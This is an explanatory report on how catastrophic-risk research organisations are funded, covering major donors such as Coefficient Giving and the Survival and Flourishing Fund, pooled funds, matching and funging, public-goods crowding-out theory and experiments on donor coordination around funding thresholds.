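# Collective giving and funding concentration in catastrophic-risk research organisations

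## Who pays for catastrophic-risk research, and how donors combine their money

Catastrophic-risk research organisations mainly study or reduce risks that could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects. Most of them work on advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. They are funded mostly by gifts, and most of that money comes from a few very large donors. A main donor is one that gives so much of a field's money that its decisions substantially change the total. Small donors are individuals who give at most tens of thousands of dollars a year and employ nobody to choose grants for them. Both kinds of donor have set up ways to pool their money, and people in the field disagree about how much difference these make.

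### The organisations and their need for gifts

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. SecureBio works on defences against engineered pathogens and accepts donations for SecureDNA, a project that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre won a grant in January 2026 to assess China's nuclear programme from open sources, and a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison won one to model the effects of nuclear war.

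As the Wisconsin group shows, much of the work happens inside larger institutions. A gift to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studies many other subjects, may be meant only for its Technology and Security Policy Center. Other projects consist of a few people with no charity of their own, so they need a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and passes it on. In the grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, METR receives its money directly, while several individual researchers receive theirs through other charities.

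Sales could hardly support most catastrophic-risk research. Everyone benefits when a pandemic is prevented, including people who paid nothing, so customers have little reason to pay for the research that helped prevent it. Many of those who would benefit are not yet born. An evaluator of AI models could charge the companies whose models it tests, but it would then depend on the firms it is supposed to judge. SecureDNA's screening protects best when every DNA supplier uses it, which is a reason not to charge for it.

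Governments pay for some of the work, but their money has a similar drawback, since it tends to come from the ministries whose weapons or policies the researchers examine. RAND began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces, and several European states support peace research institutes. The United States has no equivalent to those institutes, and private foundations there funded much of the independent work on arms control.

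### How the funders arose

Foundations began funding nuclear research decades before they funded AI safety. In 1973 the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security, and used it to build up centres at Harvard, Cornell and elsewhere. The MacArthur Foundation began its programme in 1984. Carnegie Corporation of New York started its nuclear work in the early 1980s, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, and continued it after MacArthur withdrew.

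Small donors also contributed to this older field. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, the founders of the Ploughshares Fund set it up to coordinate donations to disarmament and peace groups. In 2014 the fund took in $11 million from about 2,000 individuals and several large foundations, and it gave roughly half of its revenue to peace groups.

The largest funder of the newer field grew out of a charity evaluator. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation called Good Ventures and went for advice to GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. Together they created GiveWell Labs to look into any cause anywhere. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* dates its first work on global catastrophic risks to 2013. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began making grants for AI safety in 2015.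 It separated from GiveWell in June 2017. The two now have separate money, staff and governing bodies, though Tuna sits on GiveWell's board (GiveWell 2017).

For most of those years Open Philanthropy worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). In November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. Good Ventures remains its largest funder.

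Another of the main funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant selection for Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a notice for a round in late 2019, gave the planned total as one to two million dollars. The 2025 round was more than ten times as large.

Small donors could help fund catastrophic-risk research through two public pooled funds, which collect money from many donors and have appointed people make the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 on EA Funds, a platform of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018 and which mainly advises rich donors, opened the Emerging Challenges Fund with Giving What We Can in August 2022. Giving What We Can encourages people to give to effective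 charities and runs a platform for doing so.

The Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund are both closing. The Long-Term Future Fund had few rivals in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers were running large programmes there, as one of its outgoing managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The managers also had other work they thought more valuable, and some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Longview explains on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that a public fund needs sustained attention and that its own advantage lies in advising major donors. In August 2026, EA Funds opened a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and a narrower remit. For now, it funds biosecurity and nuclear work only where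 that work overlaps with AI.

### Ways to give, and who decides

Donors who combine their money can divide it better among charities. EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* gives the example of two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000 this year. If each donor picks a charity at random, half the time both pick the same one, leaving it with more than it can spend well and the other with nothing.

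A donor who gives directly chooses the organisation alone, but has to find out what it does, how much money it needs and who else is about to fund it.

In a pooled fund, the managers decide which grants to make, and the donor chooses only the fund. The managers may not have the final say, though. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* describes a plan for managers to recommend grants and the Centre for Effective Altruism to review them. The case for delegating is mostly about information. Staff of the new fund argue in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that donors acting alone hear mainly about the organisations that are easiest to find, which tend to be those that need more money least. The staff were raising money when they wrote this, but they also concede that some well-connected donors may find better giving opportunities than a fund does.

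Some donors give to a fund that passes their money to other funds. Since 2023, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund has passed its money to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Because both are closing, Giving What We Can's staff approached eight other possible grantmakers in 2026 and found one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, gifts arriving from October 2026 would be held until the results of that evaluation, and of a further set in early 2027, were available. For some months, donors who wanted both breadth and a vetted fund therefore had to accept a delay.

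Rich donors can get advice on grants and still make the final decision. Longview's staff investigate a possible grant and recommend it if at least two of them think it exceptional. Their written report includes the best case against the grant, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, and the donor then decides whether to approve it. Coefficient Giving also offers free advice to people who want to give significant sums, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

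The Survival and Flourishing Fund belongs here too, despite its name. It is a ["virtual fund"](Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*) 

in its organisers' own description: they run the applications and the evaluations, and donors decide where the money goes. In 2025 twelve evaluators, known as recommenders, entered estimates of how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn entered how far he wished to defer to each of them, software turned the two sets of figures into one allocation, and he could adjust the final amounts. This method is the S-process. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, uses it for several funders at once. Each chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same grant share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

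In a funder consortium, several foundations put money into one joint call for proposals. Carnegie Corporation of New York organised one on nuclear risk in April 2025 and committed up to $4 million of the initial $10.2 million, according to its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor supplied the rest. Each member keeps full control of its own grants, as ONN's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* describes, and proposals that win several backers can receive extra matching money.

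The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' first call drew nearly 500 applications and led to twelve grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the backers of each grant, and Longview is among them for ten of the twelve. One funder can therefore back most of the grants even when several funders take part. A funder network is a looser arrangement. The Peace and Security Funders Group, which has more than 50 members, maps who funds what, but each member makes its own grants.

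In regranting, a donor gives chosen individuals a budget to grant to recipients they select. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, received $200,000 from Tallinn to distribute to charitable organisations as he saw fit. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses these regrantors, whom the fund calls Speculators. Their influence extends beyond their own budgets, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a grant from one of them, according to the fund.

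A donor lottery gives one small donor the budget of a larger one. If ten people put in $5,000 each, a draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $50,000 goes. Each has a one in ten chance of directing $50,000, so on average each directs the $5,000 they put in. When the gifts are unequal, each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their gift. The advantage is that only the winner has to study the field, and directing $50,000 makes thorough study worthwhile.

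### Funding gap, counterfactual effect and marginal grant

Whoever decides where a gift goes, its effect depends on what other donors would have done. Suppose an institute has been promised $600,000 for next year and could use $1,000,000 well, but has nobody suitable to hire beyond that. Its funding gap, the further money it could use well in the period, is $400,000. A hundred small donors now give it $1,000 each.

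If nobody else would have paid, the institute has $700,000 with the gifts and would have had $600,000 without them. This $100,000 difference is the gifts' counterfactual effect on the institute's funding.

Now suppose a foundation had already decided to fill whatever gap was left at the end of the year. The institute ends with $1,000,000 whether or not the hundred people give. If they do, the foundation pays $300,000 instead of $400,000 and spends the $100,000 it saved on the next project on its list, which it would otherwise have turned down. That project is now its marginal grant, the last and least valuable grant it makes, and so the one it adds or drops when its budget changes. The small donors gave to the institute but in effect paid for the other project. Economists and donors call this funging.

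Whether donors should mind depends on how good the other project is. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that its staff try to spread money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of their funds. If a funder manages this and a small donor shares its judgement, the displaced dollar does nearly as much good as it would have done at the institute. A donor who gave because the foundation's judgement seemed wrong has more reason to mind. The letter also describes many of Coefficient Giving's best grants as far above its bar for funding. Coefficient Giving would keep these grants even on a much smaller budget, so outside gifts to the same projects are the most likely to end up paying for something else.

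### One organisation, or the whole field

The example involves two questions that discussions of small gifts often confuse. One is whether such gifts can change how much a single organisation receives, and the other is whether they can change the field's total funding or how concentrated it is.

When the foundation fills the gap, the institute gains nothing from the hundred donors, but the field has $100,000 more if the foundation spends what it saved on another catastrophic-risk project. The foundation might instead spend the money on another cause or keep it for a later year. Coefficient Giving, for example, also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

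A matched gift can add more to one organisation's funding than to the field's. Of the $548,000 recommended for METR in the 2025 round, $428,000 was a pledge to match gifts from outside donors. At a rate of one to one, a $1,000 gift brings METR $2,000. If Tallinn would otherwise have given his $1,000 to another organisation working on the same risks, the field gains only $1,000.

A field's funding concentration is harder to change than its total funding. Suppose, for illustration, that a main donor supplies $90 of every $100 in a field. If the small donors double their giving from $10 to $20 and the main donor gives the same amount, the main donor's share falls from 90% to about 82%. The small donors would have to give nine times their original amount to match the main donor. Control over grants can be more or less concentrated than the money. Regranting lets more people choose grants while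 the same donor pays. A lottery among small donors lets one person decide where to give the money they all contributed.

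## What theory predicts when large and small donors support the same organisation

When the small donors in the last example doubled their giving, the main donor's share fell only because the main donor kept giving $90. Economists who model voluntary giving usually assume instead that each donor responds to what the others give. Under some conditions, these responses completely cancel out an initial change.

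### The neutrality result

Economists call pandemic prevention a public good, because it also benefits people who paid nothing towards it. In the simplest model, each donor cares only about their own private spending and the total that goes to the public good, whoever gives it. Each donor chooses a gift, treating the others' gifts as fixed, and the solution is the set of gifts at which no donor wants to change their own.

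Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that in such a model the total does not depend on how income is divided among the donors. In the proof, the amount a donor wants to spend privately at given prices depends only on G, the total that the public good receives. Donors give whatever they do not spend privately, so each donor's income minus their gift equals some function of G. Adding these equations together gives total income minus G on one side and a sum of functions of G on the other, so total income alone determines G.

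Suppose Ana has $500,000 and Ben has $400,000, and both give to one institute. For simplicity, suppose also that each wants to keep exactly as much for private spending as the institute receives in total. Then Ana gives $200,000 and Ben gives $100,000, which leaves the institute and both donors with $300,000 each. If $50,000 were moved from Ana to Ben before they gave, each would have $450,000 and give $150,000. The institute would still get $300,000, because Ana would cut her gift by exactly what she lost and Ben would raise his by exactly what he gained.

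The proof requires that everyone who gains or loses money was already giving, and that nobody loses more than they were giving. If $200,000 moves from Ben to Ana instead, Ben has only $200,000 and stops giving, while Ana has $700,000 and gives $350,000, which leaves the institute $50,000 better off. In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved in general that a small redistribution among people who give leaves the total unchanged, while a larger one changes who gives and so changes the total.

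Government grants work in the same way. If a government taxes Ana and Ben $45,000 each and gives the $90,000 to the institute, each cuts their gift by $45,000 and the institute still ends up with $300,000, so crowding out is complete. Money from outside the group raises the total, but by less than the amount given. If a foundation that neither of them funds gives the institute $90,000, Ana and Ben cut their gifts by $30,000 each and the institute ends up with $330,000. With nine donors like Ana and Ben instead of two, the institute would gain only $9,000.

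Under this model, an organisation's budget stays the same when it persuades small donors to replace part of a main donor's grant.

Donors seldom all support a single organisation, and Warr noted that his proof does not extend directly to several public goods. Later economists found that his result often still holds when some donors give to more than one good. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, explains that if two people give to different public goods, a third who gives to both can undo a transfer between them. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the general theorem, under which money can move among donors linked in this way without changing what any public good receives.

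A main donor that funds most of a field links nearly everyone in it, including people who support different groups. If $10,000 passes from a biosecurity group's supporters to a nuclear policy group's supporters, the biosecurity group receives $10,000 less from its supporters and the nuclear group $10,000 more. The main donor can then move $10,000 of its own money from the nuclear group to the biosecurity group, leaving both budgets unchanged.

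### Warm glow

Taken literally, the model predicts far fewer donors than we observe. Ben stopped giving because the institute's budget exceeded his income, and almost everyone else would stop for the same reason. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in the model, the fraction of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows. If people have the same preferences, only the richest keep giving. A field funded mostly by a few very large fortunes looks a little like this, but people of ordinary means also give to it, and the model predicts that they would not.

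Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, list another surprising result of the 1986 paper. When people have identical preferences, everyone who gives has the same private consumption, whatever their income. A billionaire and a schoolteacher who both gave to the same institute would therefore have to spend the same amount on themselves.

In *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989), Andreoni amended the model by assuming that people also get some satisfaction, a "warm glow", from the act of giving. A donor's satisfaction then depends on their own gift g as well as on private spending x and the total G. In *Charitable Giving* (2013), Andreoni and Payne mention sympathy, guilt, social approval and the wish to follow a norm among the motives the term covers, and describe warm glow as something of a black box. Whatever the motive, in the amended model a dollar from someone else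 no longer replaces a dollar of one's own.

Suppose a donor with $50,000 to spend has satisfaction ln(x) + ln(G) + 0.02 × ln(g), where x is what she keeps, G is the organisation's total funding and g is her own gift. The logarithms mean that each further dollar counts for less. Without the last term, which represents warm glow, she would give nothing to an organisation that already had $50,000 from others. With it, she gives about $1,030 when others provide $1 million and about $1,005 when they provide $2 million. The second million therefore crowds out about $25 of her giving. Her gift would respond far more strongly to others' giving if they provided only a few thousand dollars. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that under warm glow the rate of crowding out varies with how much others already give.

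The crowd-out rate is also hard to predict when donors do not know how much the others value the cause. Barbieri and Malueg show that a grant can then reduce other gifts by less than its own amount, by exactly that amount or by more.

Warm glow makes small donors less likely to withdraw when a foundation starts funding an organisation, but it does not stop the foundation from giving less when small donors arrive. A foundation has staff who compare budgets and put each dollar where it is needed most. Its other grants play the role of a private good, since it cannot spend the money on itself. A single well-informed donor that adjusts its grants is enough to produce funging, even if everyone else gives out of habit or affection. The effect of a small gift therefore depends heavily on the rule the main donor follows.

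### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell had to choose such a rule when Good Ventures began giving large sums to the global health charities that GiveWell recommended to the public. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) illustrates the problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's funding gap alone. If Alice learns that Bob is going to fill it, her best course is to give nothing to this charity and support another one. Bob has the same incentive, so each gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to give, and the charity may get its money late. GiveWell preferred that the two be open with each other and pay half each.

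GiveWell had to apply this idea to actual donors in 2014, when Good Ventures was planning to give slightly more than all individual donors together. If Good Ventures had waited until January and then brought each charity up to its target, an individual's choice between charities would have had no effect, because a gift to one would have freed Good Ventures' money for the others. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the season in which most people give. GiveWell also decided not to report often on how much each charity had received, and promised an announcement only when a charity seemed sure to receive as much as it could use well.

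In another case, a donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports deworming programmes. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have liked it to raise $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift fully into account, it would have recommended that other donors give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two outcomes, at $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million added about $500,000 to SCI's budget. The donor agreed to this.

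Splitting the funding gap makes sense when donors disagree about the next best use of the money. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, argued that Alice and Bob might do better if they shared values and pooled what they knew. One could then fill the gap while the other funded whatever they jointly judged to be next best. She attributed the dilemma to each donor trusting their own judgement more than the other's. Donors to catastrophic-risk research often agree about the aim but disagree sharply about which work serves it, so they are likely to face this dilemma.

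### Funging, matching and splitting

In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared three possible rules for Good Ventures.

Under funging, the large donor waits and fills the remaining gap, so every strong charity gets all it can use. But individuals who notice that their gifts don't change the charity's budget have a reason to give elsewhere. Karnofsky wrote that most would probably not notice by themselves, but he did not want GiveWell's advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it.

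Dollar-for-dollar matching strengthens individuals' incentive to give, but it also lets them determine how much the large donor gives and to which charities. A popular charity with little use for more money could receive far too much.

Under splitting, the large donor pays what it considers a fair share of the funding gap, whatever others give. Each dollar from an individual then adds a dollar to the organisation's funding, and part of the gap may remain unfilled.

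The table applies these rules to the institute with a $400,000 gap and a hundred donors of $1,000 each. The last row adds a compromise in which the large donor pays half the gap, waits for the other gifts and then pays half of the remaining gap.

| Large donor's rule | Institute receives if the hundred give nothing | Institute receives if they give $100,000 | Added by each $1 they give |
|---|---|---|---|
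| Funging | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Matching, one to one | $0 | $200,000 | $2.00 |
| Splitting, half each | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1.00 |
| Half, then half of the remainder | $300,000 | $350,000 | $0.50 |

In these examples, the more a rule guarantees the institute, the less a small donor's dollar adds.

The compromise comes from GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), notes of Karnofsky's discussion with Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. In another version, the large donor tops up each charity to at least 80% of its gap. If the large donor has already paid half of the $400,000 gap, the first $120,000 from small donors adds nothing to the charity's total funding, because the large donor would have supplied it, but every dollar after that increases the total by a full dollar.

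Ali had not come across splitting before but thought it defensible, because the large donor moves first, nobody has to negotiate with thousands of people, and individuals can see how much is left for them to raise. He knew of no research on it. Economists have mostly studied matching, because fundraisers use it so often.

Matching offers often add less to a small gift than they appear to. Most have a limit. Andreoni and Payne point out that if other donors will reach the limit anyway, or if the large donor would give the full sum regardless, the match is equivalent to an unconditional grant, and a rational donor should treat it as one. They add that charities often reuse the unused part of a match in a later campaign. A small donor to METR would therefore need to know whether other gifts would use up the matching pledge from its 2025 grant and, if not, what would happen to the remaining money.

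For 2015 Karnofsky chose splitting, with an exception for the gaps GiveWell thought too important to leave to chance. GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures pay either the full $24.9 million needed to fill those gaps or half the cost of filling a wider set, whichever was greater. The wider set was made up of gaps that beat a benchmark (giving cash directly to very poor people) and also suited individual donors. Half of its cost was the greater sum, at about $44.4 million, so the full cost must have been roughly $89 million.

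Karnofsky gave two reasons for choosing 50%. It seemed fair for one large donor with strong convictions to give as much as everyone else combined, and the figure was not based on a forecast of what individuals would give. If he had based Good Ventures' share on such a forecast, Good Ventures would have given less whenever it expected individuals to give more, and splitting would have turned back into funging.

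GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016. From then on, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project set the budget for these charities based on Good Ventures' total giving and priorities, rather than on the size of the charities' funding gaps.

### When the gap carries over to next year

As a consultant to GiveWell pointed out in 2016, splitting fully protects small donors only if each year's gap is new. If any unfilled part of this year's gap carries over and the large donor pays half of that too, a small donor's gift this year reduces what the large donor pays next year.

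Suppose, as an extreme case, that a charity could use $1 billion, and every day in December a large donor pays half of the remaining gap. By the end of the month the gap is less than a dollar, whether or not anyone else has given. A person who gives with ten days to go adds about a thousandth of their gift to the final total. If the large donor instead pays half once a year, and the gap lasts three more years without shrinking, a gift loses half its effect after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three.

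Real funding gaps shrink even when nobody fills them, because a candidate takes another job or the moment for a project passes. Let x be the share of an unfilled gap that disappears this way each year, and s the share of the remaining gap that the large donor pays each year. If someone gives $1 after the large donor has paid this year's share, what it adds depends on what would have happened to that dollar's worth of need without the gift.

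In the first year a part x of it would have lapsed. The gift saves this part, which nobody else would ever have paid for. The rest, 1 − x, would have survived to the next year, when the large donor would have paid s of it. That leaves (1 − x)(1 − s), of which x lapses in the second year, and so on. What the gift adds is the sum of the parts that would have lapsed:

x + x(1 − x)(1 − s) + x[(1 − x)(1 − s)]² + … = x / (1 − (1 − x)(1 − s))

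If the large donor pays 50% (s = 0.50) and a tenth of the gap lapses each year, a $100 gift adds $18.18, since 0.10 / (1 − 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.1818. The first row below appeared in the original objection, and the second applies the same formula to a large donor that pays 80%.

| Large donor's share | 10% of the gap lapses each year | 25% lapses | 50% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18.18 | $40.00 | $66.67 |
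| 80% | $12.20 | $29.41 | $55.56 |

If the whole gap lapses each year, the gift adds its full $100. If none of it ever lapses, the gift adds nothing in the long run, though the institute gets the money sooner.

The formula assumes that the large donor measures the gap every year and automatically pays its share. In practice the link may be looser. GiveWell conceded in 2014 that a gift now might lower Good Ventures' grant the following year, but called the effect indirect and rough, because circumstances changed so much from year to year and GiveWell usually recommended round numbers. An early gift can also widen next year's gap. If an institute uses this year's gift to hire two researchers, it needs money for their salaries next year too, and a large donor that covers half the new gap then gives more because of the gift. The large donor could also remove most of the problem by paying its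 share of new needs only, or by subtracting last year's unmet gap from this year's figure.

For catastrophic-risk research, the formula favours gifts towards urgent needs. If a group has two months to brief delegates before a treaty conference, almost all of its funding gap lapses once the conference begins, whereas a gap in an institute's general budget may still be there when the main donor next reviews it.

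### What a funged dollar is worth

Because a funged dollar still pays for the large donor's marginal grant, a short formula gives its value. Call f the share of a gift that the large donor offsets. The gift's value per dollar is then

(1 − f) × value at the chosen organisation + f × value of the large donor's marginal grant.

Suppose a small donor wants to support a biosecurity institute and estimates that a dollar there does 10 units of good, on the donor's own scale for comparing charities. The main donor pays half the institute's gap each year and a quarter of the unfilled gap lapses, so a dollar adds 40 cents and f is 0.6. If the main donor's marginal grant is another biosecurity project that the small donor would score at 8, the gift is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8, or 8.8 units per dollar, which is a small loss from 10.

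If the main donor spends the freed money on something the small donor would score at 2, the small donor's gift is worth 5.2. The small donor would do better to give to an organisation worth 6 that the main donor will never fund, because the whole gift counts there. If the freed money instead goes to a project worth 12 that the main donor could not quite afford before, the gift is worth 11.2, more than the small donor expected.

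The formula also covers matching if f is allowed to be negative. Under a genuine one-to-one match, f is −1. The institute gets $2, which does 20 units of good, but the main donor has a dollar less for its marginal grant, where it would have done 8 units in the first case. The matched dollar therefore does 12 units of good, 20% more than the 10 it would have done without the match. Telling donors that the match doubles their impact overstates the gain.

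The large donor's marginal grant may also be one it makes later. In that case, the second term is the value of that later grant, discounted for the chance that the donor changes its mind or that the catastrophe happens first.

### How much the main donor should pay

Ben Hoffman, a critic of the 2015 rule, thought Good Ventures' share was much too low. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, he argued that if shares reflected how much money each side had, Good Ventures' fair share would more likely be above 80% than 50%. He also rejected the premise that a large donor must guard against being taken advantage of. Individual donors had not begun to hold back, and he saw no reason to treat them as opponents before they did.

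Hoffman posed a dilemma for GiveWell based on Good Ventures' last dollar, the least valuable one it would ever spend. If the recommended charities were a better use of money than that last dollar, Good Ventures should fill their funding gaps. If they were a worse use, it was hard to see why it was funding them at all. He argued that filling half of each gap gave the public the impression that a foundation with billions had vouched for these charities but could not afford to fund them fully. He did not accuse anyone of intending to deceive, but he suggested offering refunds to donors who felt misled.

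Karnofsky replied that a share based on what individuals currently gave would have created the incentive that splitting was meant to avoid. GiveWell expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. He thought 50% was within the range of a fair long-term share. He also disputed the dilemma, saying that Good Ventures had fully funded charities much better than the use of its last dollar. It had held back on those only slightly better because full funding would have led individuals to give elsewhere, where he thought their money would do less good. He guessed that this loss would have been larger than the small gain from Good Ventures' own dollars.

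The disagreement depends on what small donors do once the main donor has filled the funding gap. If most would turn to much weaker charities, or give less, the main donor has good reason to leave them room. If many would look for neglected projects instead, full funding could be better for the field, because small donors would stop paying for projects a foundation had already examined and start finding ones it had missed. Hoffman, though, knew of people who had held back from investigating a promising charity for fear of intruding on the Open Philanthropy Project, so he thought the greater danger was that a large donor crowds out attention.

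The main donor's share also has a minimum, below which some good work goes unfunded. Suppose the strongest organisations in a field could use $100 million and small donors can raise $10 million. If the main donor covers half of the $100 million, $40 million of good work has no funding. If it covers 80%, the shortfall is $10 million, and it must cover 90% to close it. The minimum share is one minus the fraction of the total that small donors can raise. GiveWell's charities received tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals, so an even split was at least conceivable for them. In a field with fewer small donors, an even split leaves more good work unfunded, unless the split itself attracts new donors.

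When a main donor leaves part of the funding gap open, each dollar from small donors adds most to an organisation's budget, at least for that year. But making small gifts count is a poor reason to leave good projects short of money. Karnofsky gave a better reason, that new donors will come if there is something left for them to fund.

### Thresholds

The analysis so far assumes that each extra dollar buys a little more work, but some projects need a minimum sum before they can begin. An institute that wants to test how well DNA suppliers screen their orders may need to hire two people for a year at a cost of $300,000, and it cannot responsibly hire them with only $200,000.

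Three hundred small donors with $1,000 each can start one project of this size if they all choose it, but if they spread their gifts evenly over ten, each project gets $30,000 and none begins. Neutrality does not cause this failure. Even donors who care only about results and know exactly what the project costs have no reason to give unless enough others will. Nobody giving and everybody funding the same project are both stable outcomes, because a lone gift of $1,000 achieves nothing, while the last $1,000 after 299 people have given starts the whole project.

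A gift towards a funding threshold matters only if the other gifts fall short by no more than its amount. Suppose that money below the threshold would otherwise sit idle, and that the project does as much good per dollar as other work the donor could support. A $1,000 gift that completes a $300,000 budget then makes all $300,000 of work possible. The gift is expected to do more good than the alternative if its chance of completing the budget is greater than one in 300. A donor who knows only that the institute is raising money has little idea whether the chance is that high.

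One remedy is for everyone to pay an equal share of the cost, which economists call the 1/n rule. Ali explained to Karnofsky that, if people cannot coordinate, this is the only simple rule that raises exactly the target amount when everyone follows it. Donors need to know how many of them there are, however, and one refusal leaves the project short. An organisation can limit a donor's risk to a delay by promising to return the money if it misses the target.

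A pooled fund avoids the problem, because its managers know the total and can either grant the full $300,000 at once or spend it on something else. A donor lottery also avoids it, for people who would rather not leave the choice to managers. Pooling also saves work for the organisation, which would otherwise have to persuade three hundred people and reassure each of them that the others will give.

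A main donor can help by funding only part of a project. If it commits $250,000 to the screening project, small donors need to find $50,000, which fifty people can do. The large gift may then bring in gifts that would not otherwise have come, the reverse of what Warr's model predicts. The threshold also strengthens the case for small donors to give when the main donor waits, provided that it would not have stepped in. Then f is zero, and the pooled $300,000 pays for a whole project that would not otherwise have existed.

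If the main donor would have paid the full cost anyway, a threshold makes little difference to the comparison, and the pool frees $300,000 for the main donor's next choice. Pooled money has the greatest effect on projects that need a substantial minimum and that the main donor has declined because it lacks staff time, faces legal limits or disagrees about their value. Contributors to the pool gain most if its managers can identify these projects and judge them better than the main donor did.

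## Experiments and account data from charities in general

Economists have tested parts of this theory on students in laboratories, on people who receive fundraising letters, and with the accounts of food banks, shelters and similar charities. None of these tests studied catastrophic-risk research organisations. They can show that an effect exists and its direction, but its size may be quite different in a field where one donor pays for most of the work.

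Donors to pandemic research can hardly tell whether it has made a pandemic less likely, so they may rely more on a large funder's judgement than donors to a shelter, who can find out fairly easily whether it has beds and fills them. If so, evidence from other charities understates a large funder's influence on donors to pandemic research.

### Choosing among several projects

In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) tested how much harder it is for donors to reach a minimum budget when several projects compete for their gifts. They recruited 240 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bologna and put them into groups of four that stayed together for twelve rounds. Each round, every member received 55 tokens and decided, without talking to the others, how many to keep and how many to put into one or more collective accounts.

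Each token a participant kept was worth two points. A collective account paid out only if the group put in at least 132 of its 220 tokens, and the group lost any tokens in an account that fell short. An account that reached the threshold paid every member, including those who had given nothing, one point for each token in it plus a bonus, usually of 30 points. Each of the four members earned 110 points if they all kept everything, and 206 if each put 33 tokens into the same account and it paid the usual bonus. A hundred points were worth one euro, and participants earned €19.58 on average for about 50 minutes.

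Twelve groups played each of five versions.

| Accounts open to the group | Rounds in which the group reached a threshold | Average gift per person, out of 55 tokens | Average earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.6% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four, all equal | 47.9% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 80.6% | 36.2 | 188 |
| Four, all equal, with one suggested at random | 63.2% | 30.2 | 166 |
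| Four, one with a lower bonus | 37.5% | 27.2 | 130 |

Nine of the twelve groups with a single account reached the threshold in the first round, but none of the groups with four equal accounts did. Groups learned from their failures, and by the last four rounds the success rate was 79% with one account and 56% with four, a difference that could be chance with so few groups. But the failures meant that a third of the people with four equal accounts earned less than they would have by keeping every token, compared with a tenth of those with one account.

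The problem disappeared when one account was clearly the best. A random suggestion on the screen helped somewhat, but the result was too close to the others to be sure of this.

In the last version, three accounts paid a bonus of 40 points and the fourth paid 30. The group would have done best by agreeing on the fourth, because everyone could see that it was different. People split their tokens among the three better accounts and earned less than in any other version. Donors who each look for the best organisation in a field with several good ones run the same risk.

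A shortage of money does not explain the failures. In another version of the experiment, each person had 220 tokens, enough for the group to fund all four accounts. People gave a smaller share of their tokens (44%, compared with 52% when they had four equal accounts and the smaller budget), and groups funded all four accounts in only 24% of rounds.

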